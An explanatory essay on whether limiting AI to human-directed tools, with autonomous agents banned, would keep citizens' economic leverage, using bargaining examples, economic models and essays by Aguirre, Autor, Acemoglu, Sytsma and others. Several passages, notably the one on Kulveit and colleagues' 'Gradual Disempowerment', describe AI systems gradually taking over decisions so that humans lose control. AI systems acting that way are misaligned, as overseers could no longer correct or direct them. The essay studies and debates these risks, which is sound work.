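# Whether AI tools without autonomous agents would remove citizens' economic leverage

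## What tool AI is and where citizens' leverage comes from

Tool AI is artificial intelligence for which people set the goals and make or approve the important decisions, however capable the system is. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps without waiting for someone to approve each important action. Some researchers and advocacy groups want societies to build tools and prohibit agents, or at least the most general and capable ones, chiefly because they fear that people would lose control of them.

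People can also lose influence to other people, and a ban on agents may or may not help with that. Governments and employers listen to ordinary people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. An elite, meaning the people who control the state, large firms or the main AI systems, would have less reason to listen if machines supplied all of this. A very good tool in the hands of relatively few people might be enough to bring this about, though writers who worry about it often picture autonomous machines.

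### From Google Maps to "meaningful human control"

Holden Karnofsky gave an early and much-quoted statement of the distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

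In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the data they have. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and other actions that score well. Since the calculation is the same, Karnofsky saw no reason why a tool should be less intelligent than an agent, and he thought programmers could nearly always replace the execution step with a summary. For example, IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

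A tool in this sense hardly ever acts (Karnofsky allowed for some simple data-gathering), so somebody has to carry out its recommendations. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition would push people from tools to agents. It uses the same strict definition, in which humans approve and carry out every action.

Later proposals are looser. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asks whether a system is under "meaningful human control". This requires people to be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does and not to hand key decisions over to it. It also requires that, to the extent that the system acts by itself, it come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must give the probability that some event happens and a reason to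 believe that number, as engineers already do for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre thought that most AI systems at the time met the requirement for human involvement.

A system that passes this test may still take actions. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre's examples of tool AI include advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so his category covers some programs that Karnofsky would have called agents. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published after a meeting in New Orleans, defines meaningful human control as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. Read literally, this means people would have meaningful control even over a system that made every decision itself, provided someone was able to step in.

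The difference between these definitions affects how much work is left for people. Karnofsky's tools need a person for nearly every action, while Aguirre's need a person for every important decision, and someone has to settle which decisions are important. Neither definition specifies how many people must be involved or who they are. AI tools could meet Aguirre's definition in a country where a few thousand executives and officials made all the important decisions and the tools did most of the rest.

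Software that handles insurance claims can be a tool or an agent. If it reads a claim and recommends a payment, and an adjuster decides and sends the money, it is a tool by any definition. Suppose instead that the adjuster sets the amount and tells the software to pay it, and the software fills in the forms, transfers the money, writes to the customer and stops. It is still a tool by Aguirre's definition, because the adjuster made the decision that mattered. But if a manager tells the software to clear the backlog, and it spends the day opening several hundred claims, requesting missing documents, setting the amounts and paying them, it is an agent, even if the manager reviews a sample at the end of the day.

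The middle case is hard to classify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a product as an agent only if, among other requirements, it can reliably make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) on its own from a high-level instruction, and can change things on a computer as well as talk. A program that fills in forms, moves money and writes a letter might qualify if it can also handle other kinds of task.

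The same model could also run in all three ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most). Staufer and colleagues found single products that spanned most of this scale. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds by itself once the user has sent a request. HubSpot's platform for business agents requires approval by default, but customers can set agents to start automatically when data changes and work in the background without approval.

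Agents are already in wide use. The index documents 30 of them and cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62 percent of respondents, from 1,993 companies, reported that their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. A world with only AI tools is therefore a policy proposal, which Aguirre was still making in May 2026 in the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

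### What people can withhold

Economic leverage is the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold labor, taxes or spending that others need. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the balance of power between citizens and rulers, hypothesizes that industrialization gave ordinary people an unusual amount of this power. Factories gathered large numbers of workers in cities, where they could organize and strike. States came to rely on broad tax bases and on the willingness of millions to fight. The essay acknowledges that scholars don't agree on which of these developments caused democracy, but argues that each made rulers more vulnerable when people refused to cooperate.

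Labor is the most familiar source of leverage. Strikers' bargaining power is roughly proportional to the output they can stop, so they have little if production barely dips when they walk out.

Taxes give citizens less direct leverage. Many employees cannot refuse to pay income tax, because their employer deducts it from their wages. But a government that depends on taxing people's earnings has an interest in those people earning, and it loses revenue when they work less, leave the country or move into the informal economy.

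Service in the army or the police is also labor, but a ruler who loses it can no longer make everyone else obey. Mass armies needed large numbers of ordinary people to accept terrible risks, and mobilization produced demands for representation and for a fair division of the burdens of war. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that if AI lets a government use fewer people for surveillance, policing and fighting, fewer people can constrain it by refusing. It acknowledges that even an autonomous force would need supply chains and maintenance.

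The last of the four channels is consumer spending. Firms need buyers, so citizens can threaten a boycott. This is probably the weakest channel, because most people of working age spend what they earn. If they lost their wages, they would stop most of their spending and pay much less tax. Losing leverage over labor would therefore also weaken citizens' leverage through spending and taxes.

Economic leverage is different from legal rights. Retired people can vote but have no labor to withhold, and foreign workers on temporary visas are usually in the opposite position. A strike gives workers leverage because it causes a loss, so even a perfectly protected right to strike would give no leverage in a factory that runs without workers. Rights and leverage may well support each other. One body of research calls political parties, courts and civil society a "protective belt" around democracy, and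 *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* asks what material conditions make such institutions powerful. People disagree about whether rights would last if those conditions disappeared.

### A pay cut without a lost job

Labor economists often describe the bargain between a worker and an employer with a short formula:

*wage = outside option + bargaining share × surplus*

The outside option is what the worker could get elsewhere. The surplus is the gap between that and the most the employer would pay to keep the worker. The bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker.

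Suppose a technician could earn $40,000 elsewhere. Finding and training a replacement would be slow and expensive, so her employer would pay up to $60,000 to keep her. The surplus is $20,000. If she gets half of it, her wage is $50,000.

Now the employer buys a tool that guides a newcomer through the job. The technician does the same work as before, but a replacement would be useful within days, so the employer would pay at most $44,000 to keep her. The surplus shrinks to $4,000, and her half brings her wage to $42,000.

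| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most the employer would pay | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| Outside option | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Surplus | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Wage, at a share of one half | $50,000 | $42,000 |
| Employer's loss if she leaves | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Her pay falls by 16 percent, although nobody has lost a job and the tool has made no decisions. The bottom row shows her leverage in dollars, which is the most the employer would pay minus what she costs. It falls by 80 percent. Bargaining harder on her own would not restore her old wage, because even if she captured the entire surplus, she would get only $44,000.

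The example assumes that her outside option stays fixed, which is optimistic. If other employers buy the same tool, they will also offer technicians less. If that lowers her outside option to $35,000 and the surplus stays at $4,000, her wage is $37,000.

A tool can also raise the wage in this formula. Suppose it makes an experienced technician far more productive but is nearly useless to a novice. The surplus might then rise to $30,000 and the wage to $55,000. Economists call a machine a substitute if it lowers demand for a worker's labor and a complement if it raises demand, and a tool can be either. Aguirre expects automation to divide people along these lines, into those who keep working in the automated version of the job, generally with more skill and higher pay, and those whose labor is worth little. A ban on agents would not by itself determine which of these happens to a worker. An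 essay in *Prospect* lists the choice between tools and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine able to do most human mental work) separately from the choice between automating people's tasks and expanding what people can do, though it describes the two choices as related.

### Needed together, replaceable one at a time

The employer in the example still needs a technician. Arguments about AI and leverage often go wrong here by confusing two questions: whether output would collapse if everybody stopped work, and whether any particular person or group can cause a loss by stopping work.

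*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. If so, there could be plenty of work, and production would stop without the people doing it. But whether any one worker could win a raise by threatening to quit would depend on how long it took to replace them. Citizens' leverage through taxes and military service also depends on numbers, because a government can lose one taxpayer or soldier much more easily than it can lose a large group of them.

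Groups connect the two questions. A tool could remove workers' leverage as individuals without reducing their leverage as a group. Say the employer has 100 technicians, each with a surplus of $4,000 once the tool arrives. If they bargain one by one, they have a total of $400,000 to share with the employer. But an employer who can replace one technician in days may be unable to replace 100 in a week. Suppose it would pay up to $2 million above their combined outside options to avoid losing all of them at once. A union that bargained for everyone and got the same half share would win $1 million, or $10,000 each, which would bring every technician back to $50,000.

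That result holds only if the technicians can act together and the employer can't find 100 newcomers and put them to work before the strike hurts. If the tool is good enough and enough people are looking for jobs, the employer can replace the technicians in time. The $2 million then shrinks toward $400,000 and the wage returns to $42,000, with or without a union, even though the firm needs 100 technicians as much as before.

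## The case that tool AI keeps people necessary

Supporters of a ban on AI agents can argue that the ban would also protect people's economic leverage. Somebody has to set a tool's goals and make the important decisions, so an economy that relied on AI tools would still need people, and whoever controlled that economy would have to keep those people willing to work.

Aguirre makes this argument most directly in the *Executive summary* of *Keep The Future Human*. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. Many systems have only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else, and AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre thinks the combination makes humans so effective, and that only a system with all three properties would let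 people be "wholesale replaced".

An AI system that lacks generality, capability or autonomy leaves a gap for a person to fill, because most jobs consist of many different tasks, plus deciding which to do next. A narrow system can take over some of the tasks, but a person has to do the rest. A general and capable system without autonomy could help with all of them, but a person would have to tell it what to do and judge the result. Aguirre doesn't think humanity would lose much by forgoing systems with all three properties, because it already has physicists and biologists who would make good use of better tools.

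But people can lose leverage long before machines replace them completely. In chapter 9 of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years" even if nobody builds AGI, although he expects AI agents to take over many fewer whole jobs. He adds that skilled work such as interpreting law or giving medical advice may be at least as vulnerable as less skilled work.

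Aguirre finds some reassurance in models by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators. As Aguirre summarizes them, automating more pieces of people's jobs raises both productivity and wages until machines can do the entire job. After that, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse. He concludes that by stopping short of AGI, people would get "the productivity without the vanished human wages".

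This conclusion assumes that banning agents would also keep machines' share of the work below the turning point. In Aguirre's summary, the turning point depends on how much of the work machines do, whereas the ban restricts how independently they do it. If tools could do nearly all the work in most jobs while a few people directed them, wages might collapse even with the ban in force. Aguirre doesn't estimate where the turning point lies or how close very good tools would bring the economy to it.

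### Tools that make skill more valuable

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful about what tools could do for workers. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he argues that expertise, meaning the knowledge or competence a task requires, earns a premium if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, while most states require no training for crossing guards. This makes controllers expensive to replace, which also gives them leverage.

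According to Autor, computers were very good at following explicit rules. They took over much of the work of clerks and production workers, and they made the judgment of doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable by giving them information faster. He thinks AI could reverse this because, although it is unreliable at following rules, it can learn from examples the know-how that experts cannot fully put into words, and so support their kind of judgment. With its guidance, people with some relevant training could make decisions that only elite experts make now.

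Autor's main example predates modern AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make better decisions, but would not have created the occupation by themselves. Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who created training programs and certification, and who fought the American Medical Association to change the rules on who could practice.

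Autor argues that AI wouldn't let employers hire just anyone, because most tools are useless or dangerous to people without basic training. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house with the help of a YouTube video. An electrician might find the video very useful, but Autor would be in trouble as soon as his fuse box differed from the one on the screen.

Autor cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which AI-suggested replies made customer service workers about 14 percent more productive, and novices reached the level of experienced colleagues in three months instead of ten. He rightly takes this as a case of a tool adding to workers' expertise, but it is less encouraging for their leverage, because an employer can replace an experienced worker seven months sooner.

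Some tools make expertise worthless. London cab drivers train for years to memorize the city's streets, and Autor acknowledges that navigation apps have made this knowledge obsolete. These apps are tools in the strictest sense, and Karnofsky used one to explain what he meant by a tool. Autor contrasts the cab drivers with air traffic controllers, who could do very little without radar and radios. Drivers and controllers both make all the decisions themselves, so keeping humans in charge does not explain why technology destroyed the value of one skill and created the value of the other.

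Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He doesn't expect a future without jobs, partly because he thinks low birth rates will make rich countries run out of workers before they run out of jobs. He fears a future in which people supply only generic labor and anyone can do any job. "In this world, labor is disposable," he writes, and most wealth goes to the owners of AI patents. Everyone in such a world could have a job and still have almost no individual leverage.

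### Three ways to repair an airplane

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They argue that AI will often be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them, because collaboration requires much less reliability. Nobody would accept a robot surgeon that failed in the middle of a bypass operation, but a stethoscope only has to help a doctor make a better diagnosis than the doctor would without it. AI that is often right but sometimes badly wrong can therefore be a useful adviser long before it is safe to use unsupervised.

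This is a good reason to expect people to keep working alongside unreliable AI, but it gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. The economists themselves say that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

They illustrate the choice with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000 in 2024:

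- The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. The worker needs only basic proficiency with tools and a willingness to follow directions.
- The AMT Assistant (the initials stand for the mechanics' job title) recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then diagnose rarer and harder problems. It also fills in the paperwork.
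- AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and then supports them in that work.

With the Automator, mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because their training would no longer be scarce. The Assistant would help mechanics in general, but experienced ones might face more competition from juniors. Liftoff would help the mechanics who use it without hurting others, since hardly anyone does the new work yet.

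Airlines could still buy any of these under a ban on agents. The Automator is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because a person carries out every step. It could also meet Aguirre's looser standard if one certified mechanic approved the important decisions for a whole hangar of untrained workers.

Acemoglu and his coauthors generalize from such cases to five kinds of technology:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
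|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Makes machines better at their existing tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automates workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
| Creates new tasks for workers | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Up |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for experts | Up or down |

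A better cable stripper may or may not benefit electricians, because working faster may drive down the price of their work. In this scheme, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. In 2024, Autor hoped mainly for technologies that let less expert workers do experts' tasks. He and his coauthors now classify those technologies as ambiguous.

New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs do not always give workers leverage. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and paid low wages because people could learn the work quickly.

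In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper. The definition seems clear, but it is hard to apply because most real technologies combine several of the five kinds. A company could honestly describe the same product as helping mechanics and as reducing the need for trained ones.

The economists present this as a possibility and say that pro-worker AI "is not the norm". Leading firms expect to earn more by automating expertise than by creating new tasks for workers, and many AI researchers regard AGI as the highest goal of their field. A ban on agents might weaken the motive to pursue AGI, but firms would still have a financial motive to automate expertise.

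### An economy that cannot grow without people

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by the policy research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) models the economy in two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists humans and never fully replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as humans and can copy themselves. Sytsma assumes the agents are safe and do what people want.

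The two worlds produce goods and services in different ways:

*Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65*

*Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65*

K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω (omega) is the number of humans whose work each agent does, which Sytsma puts between one and ten. He adds agents to human workers in the second equation because he treats the two as perfect substitutes.

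AI also affects research, which raises A. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of one to 20 human researchers. More researchers produce more ideas, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so slow population growth limits progress in Tool World. In Agent World, buying more computing hardware allows more agents to run. Agents become able to replicate sometime between 2026 and 2030, and from then on their number can grow faster than the stock of hardware as computing gets cheaper.

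Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, calculated the economy's path from 2025 to 2045, and did this 1,000 times.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
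| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Its GDP in 2045 is on average 3.55 times Tool World's in the results table, which the text variously rounds to three, 3.6 and "nearly four". A few runs with explosive growth pull the average up. At the median gap of 2.6 points, Agent World would be only about 65 percent larger after 20 years. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, because Agent World's agents are too few or too inefficient.

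The equations can also give a rough idea of people's leverage, although Sytsma does not use them for this. If a tenth of human workers went on strike in Tool World, output would immediately fall by about 6.6 percent. In an Agent World whose agents do nine times as much work as all the humans, it would fall by less than 0.7 percent. Tool World's dependence on people holds back its growth, but it also makes a strike more damaging.

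Sytsma assumes from the start that people remain necessary in Tool World, so none of this is evidence that tools would keep them necessary. He says its slower growth is unsurprising, since he defined it as an economy limited by the size of the human population. The model shows how much output a society might give up if tools kept people necessary and agents did not.

The tools in the model are also weak. They help production only indirectly, by speeding up research, and after 20 years they have made the economy just 3 percent larger than it would be without AI. Tool World has nothing like a claims program that lets one insurance adjuster do the work of ten. It is therefore a poor guide to a world with extremely capable tools, which is the one that matters for this argument.

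Sytsma also does not report wages or labor's share of income. He fixes capital's share of output at 35 percent in both worlds and leaves out how income is distributed. If employers paid for labor according to what it added to output, the other 65 percent would go to human workers in Tool World, however good the tools became. In Agent World, human workers would have to split it with the agents' owners. Sytsma also treats all human workers as interchangeable, so his model cannot show whether a tool makes particular workers easier to replace.

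Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be worth choosing only if its benefits outside the model, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Someone who thinks political freedom depends on economic leverage could easily value that leverage at more than this, but would still need a reason to believe that real tools would preserve it.

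### How many people it takes to direct a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that once machines can do a task cheaply, its value falls and people turn to tasks that machines cannot yet do. On their view, human labor could still be needed even if AI eventually did everything that people do at work today.

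The shift they predict toward controlling AI has a precedent in factories, where workers once did most things by hand and now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. People will also have to specify what they want AI to do, which is harder than it sounds, just as it is when hiring outside programmers. Many jobs also include work that is easy to overlook. Truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, make repairs and deal with customers, and much of this will be harder to automate than highway driving.

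Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will do most to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also expect the transition to take decades. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. A slow transition would give workers time to learn new skills, and perhaps to organize.

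However, they are skeptical of requiring a human to approve every action, the form of control that would employ the most people. They argue that this would remove most of the benefit of automation, and that either the human would come to approve actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring systems that call a person only when something looks wrong, and automatic shutdowns. These methods are attractive largely because they increase the span of supervision, the number of AI-run tasks that one person can direct and check at once. Market forces that reward firms for controlling AI well will also reward them for doing it with fewer people. Control could make up a growing share of human work while the total amount of human work shrinks.

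Whether better tools shrink employment in a field depends partly on how much more people buy when prices fall. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless, so tools there might not reduce employment. By contrast, farming's share of American workers fell from about 35 percent in 1900 to about 1 percent in 2022, even though Americans were not eating less. Other industries grew and employed people instead. Autor expects this to happen again, but he admits that no economic law makes new work keep up with automation, and he cites evidence that it had recently been falling behind.

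The case for tool AI therefore rests on the premise that directing tools takes many people. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 adjusters each settle ten claims a day, and a new tool lets each of them settle 100 while still approving every payment. Cheaper processing does not increase the number of car accidents, so the insurer now needs only 100 adjusters. A law requiring a human to approve every payment would protect those 100 jobs but not the other 900.

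## The case that tool AI alone removes leverage

The 900 adjusters the insurer no longer needs would keep their economic leverage if they found other work that was just as hard to do without. Several widely read essays predict that people in their position would not find such work, and that an elite that stopped needing people would also stop serving them. Most of these essays assume AI that can do nearly all work, often by itself, but much of their reasoning would apply just as well to tools.

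### Why elites look after people they need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which people keep the economy and the state working for their benefit. They have explicit influence through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicit influence because neither the economy nor the state could run without them. By the paper's figures, workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Even self-interested rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, because they needed workers, taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than voting, but think people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

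Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether the organizations stay in power. They credit the better treatment of citizens over the past few centuries to Enlightenment ideas, growing wealth and the incentives of states that needed educated, productive populations. They expect AI to add to the wealth and affect the ideas in some complicated way, but to remove the incentives.

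Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy needs the whole population to operate. If that stopped being true, he worries, a small group could become rich enough to control government policy in practice, leaving everyone else without influence. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. A fortune made from AI tools would buy as much influence as one made from autonomous agents.

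The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that European elites of the 19th and 20th centuries gave up wealth and power because riots and strikes threatened their safety and interrupted production. Even a feudal lord could not grow his own food or run his estate alone, so he had obligations to the clerk, the butcher and the blacksmith. An elite that could replace all these people with AI and robots would have no material interest in their health or education, and no reason to pay them a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and assumes both human-level AGI and capable humanoid robots.

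### Knowledge that moves from workers into machines

*The Turing Trap* (2022), by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, is the earliest of these essays and assumes the least about what AI can do. Brynjolfsson argues that augmenting workers, by helping them do things nobody could do before, makes them more valuable. Automating what they already do makes them easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power both at work and in politics. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but people who lived on their share could do little to stop the owners from taking it back. Brynjolfsson calls this position the Turing trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human.

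His explanation is based on who holds useful knowledge. Nobody can keep in their head everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so a firm depends on what many people know. It can't own that knowledge or take it from them. Economists who study incomplete contracts (agreements that cannot cover every situation in advance) have shown that people who control an asset essential to a firm can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. Once a company has captured the knowledge in software, the company can own it, copy it and concentrate it among a few people.

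All of this can happen with tools. The technician lost most of her leverage this way when her employer bought a tool to guide newcomers. The distinction between automating and augmenting is therefore different from the one between agents and tools, and a ban on agents would leave firms free to buy tools that automate. Brynjolfsson thinks they would often want to, because labor is the largest item in almost every company's budget and it is easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business around something new.

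Carvalho adds that the owners of the software may gain the leverage that workers lose. After a company has cut its staff and reorganized around AI, its supplier can raise the price and take much of the savings. The leading AI companies could even cut off a country's access, which would be equivalent to calling a national strike. This would be harder if good AI were cheap to develop and run anywhere, which Carvalho considered more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But cheap AI would not make employers need workers again, and he thinks mutual dependence between classes could break down either way.

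People might also make themselves easier to replace by not learning skills, and a coding tool could discourage them as effectively as an agent could. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median participant in programming contests, and its successor beat 85 percent of participants. Carvalho points out that a student who reads this has less reason to learn to code. If enough students gave up, the same program might beat 95 percent of the next generation without having improved.

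### Firms that shrink from the bottom

Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works faster and better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year. It might let the best analyst do the work of ten, or it might replace all the analysts. They expect the second outcome in the end, and call the process "pyramid replacement", because large office-based companies have many junior employees at the bottom and few senior ones at the top:

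1. Firms hire fewer people for entry-level jobs.
2. They stop entry-level hiring, and junior hiring shrinks quickly.
3. Entry-level jobs disappear, and the cuts begin to reach management.
4. AI performs almost every role.
5. Only the top executives are left, directing a large number of AI agents and tools.
6. Some boards decide that their companies would do better without any human employees.

The early stages need only a tool that lets each remaining employee do more. When an analyst with a tool can do the work of ten, the firm can stop hiring and let the others leave over time. Drago and Laine bring in agents for the later stages, when AI works better without people interrupting it. A ban on agents would rule out companies with no employees, because a person would have to set goals and make important decisions. How close a firm could legally get to having only executives would depend on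 which decisions count as important and how many one executive can make in a day.

The essay briefly considers a future in which AI stays "mostly tool-like". Entrepreneurs might then succeed long after machines had taken over most human labor, because they would direct the machines. Drago and Laine contrast this with a future in which investors launch hundreds of AI-run companies without needing founders. Tool AI would preserve founders' economic role, but most people don't found companies.

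They also list things that could slow the process, including regulation, unions and skeptical managers. They expect small businesses and physical work to change later than large offices.

Their title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do badly at raising ordinary people's living standards. They argue that AI resembles coal or oil more than the plow or the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to produce, a few companies control it, and a government that lives off the proceeds does not need its citizens' earnings. The country would become a kind of rentier state, funded mainly by income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens. The best outcome they can imagine is a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital cannot change anything. Researchers disagree about how reliably resource wealth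 makes governments neglect their people.

This comparison doesn't depend on autonomy either, since it concerns where the government's money comes from. If anything, it fits tools better than agents, because an oil industry still needs engineers and drillers. It needs far fewer of them than there are people in the country, and the same would be true of workers in an economy that ran on AI tools.

Sharing the proceeds of AI with citizens might not restore their leverage over the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on money the state collected from AI companies, the state would gain leverage over them.

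### What a ban on agents would prevent

Some of the worst outcomes in these essays require autonomous AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing decisions to AI, because companies with close human oversight would be too slow. Most economic activity might eventually serve goals unrelated to people, and executives and officials would lose control along with everyone else. An effective ban on agents would prevent this, because people would still make the decisions.

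Limiting AI to tools would also make Carvalho's most extreme scenario harder to reach. He imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. The family would sell nothing, employ nobody and pay hardly any tax. If the robots were only tools, the family would have to direct them or hire people to do so, though it might not need many people.

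But even if humans stay in charge of AI, those humans could be an elite. Carvalho opens his paper with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and he suggests that the yogurt stands for the human elite that AI will create. A ban on agents could make that elite more secure, because its members would no longer have to fear losing control of their machines.

Amodei argues that when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, and their wages may rise. He doubts that this will last with AI, because developers look for the things their models do badly and usually fix them within months. This is where a ban on agents would matter most to workers, because the law would reserve the important decisions for people however good the models became.

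Amodei's other reasons for pessimism also apply to tools. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It affects finance, consulting and law at the same time, so someone who loses a job in one can't easily move to another. And it seems to overtake less able workers first, so more able workers may be the only people worth employing to direct it.

| Argument | Steps that tools could bring about | Steps that need autonomous AI |
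|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | Companies capture workers' knowledge in software, and workers lose bargaining power | Only the extreme case of a fully automated economy |
| Drago and Laine | Firms stop hiring juniors; governments live off AI profits | Firms run without managers or founders |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Labor's share of income falls; citizens come to depend on the state | AI makes the decisions, and the economy stops serving people |
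| Carvalho | AI suppliers can cut off customers; people stop learning skills | Wealthy households live without employees |
| Amodei | Owners turn great fortunes into political influence | AI works alone for weeks and can do most or all jobs |

### The argument with tools only

Without the steps that need autonomous AI, four premises are left:

1. A few people with AI tools can do the work of many.
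2. The people they displace find no equally essential work.
3. Elites get their income and security from the few who remain.
4. Political institutions weaken once a mass withdrawal of labor, taxes and cooperation would cost elites little.

If the first three are true, most people lose their economic leverage. The fourth is needed to conclude that they would lose their political voice too.

The argument doesn't require mass unemployment. Suppose all 900 adjusters found jobs the next day as waiters and dog walkers. They would have wages to spend and would pay some tax, but a strike by dog walkers would not worry a government or a large company very much. Good employment figures would not be enough to show that people had kept their leverage, because "equally essential" is a more demanding standard than "employed".

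The premises can also fail separately, and people dispute them on different grounds:

| Premise | Disputes that test it |
|---|---|
| A few people with tools can do the work of many | Whether replacing workers takes autonomy, and how many AI-run tasks one person can supervise |
| Displaced people find no equally essential work | What earlier machines did to workers, and what AI has done to jobs and pay so far |
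| Elites rely only on the few who remain | Whether small groups of essential workers keep leverage, and how many willing people a government needs to use force |
| Institutions weaken once mass withdrawal costs little | Whether political voice rests on more than labor, whether governments ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need, and whether ownership and law can replace being needed |

People also disagree about whether AI limited to tools would stay that way. If firms gradually let their tools act without approval, the outcomes that require autonomous AI would become possible again.

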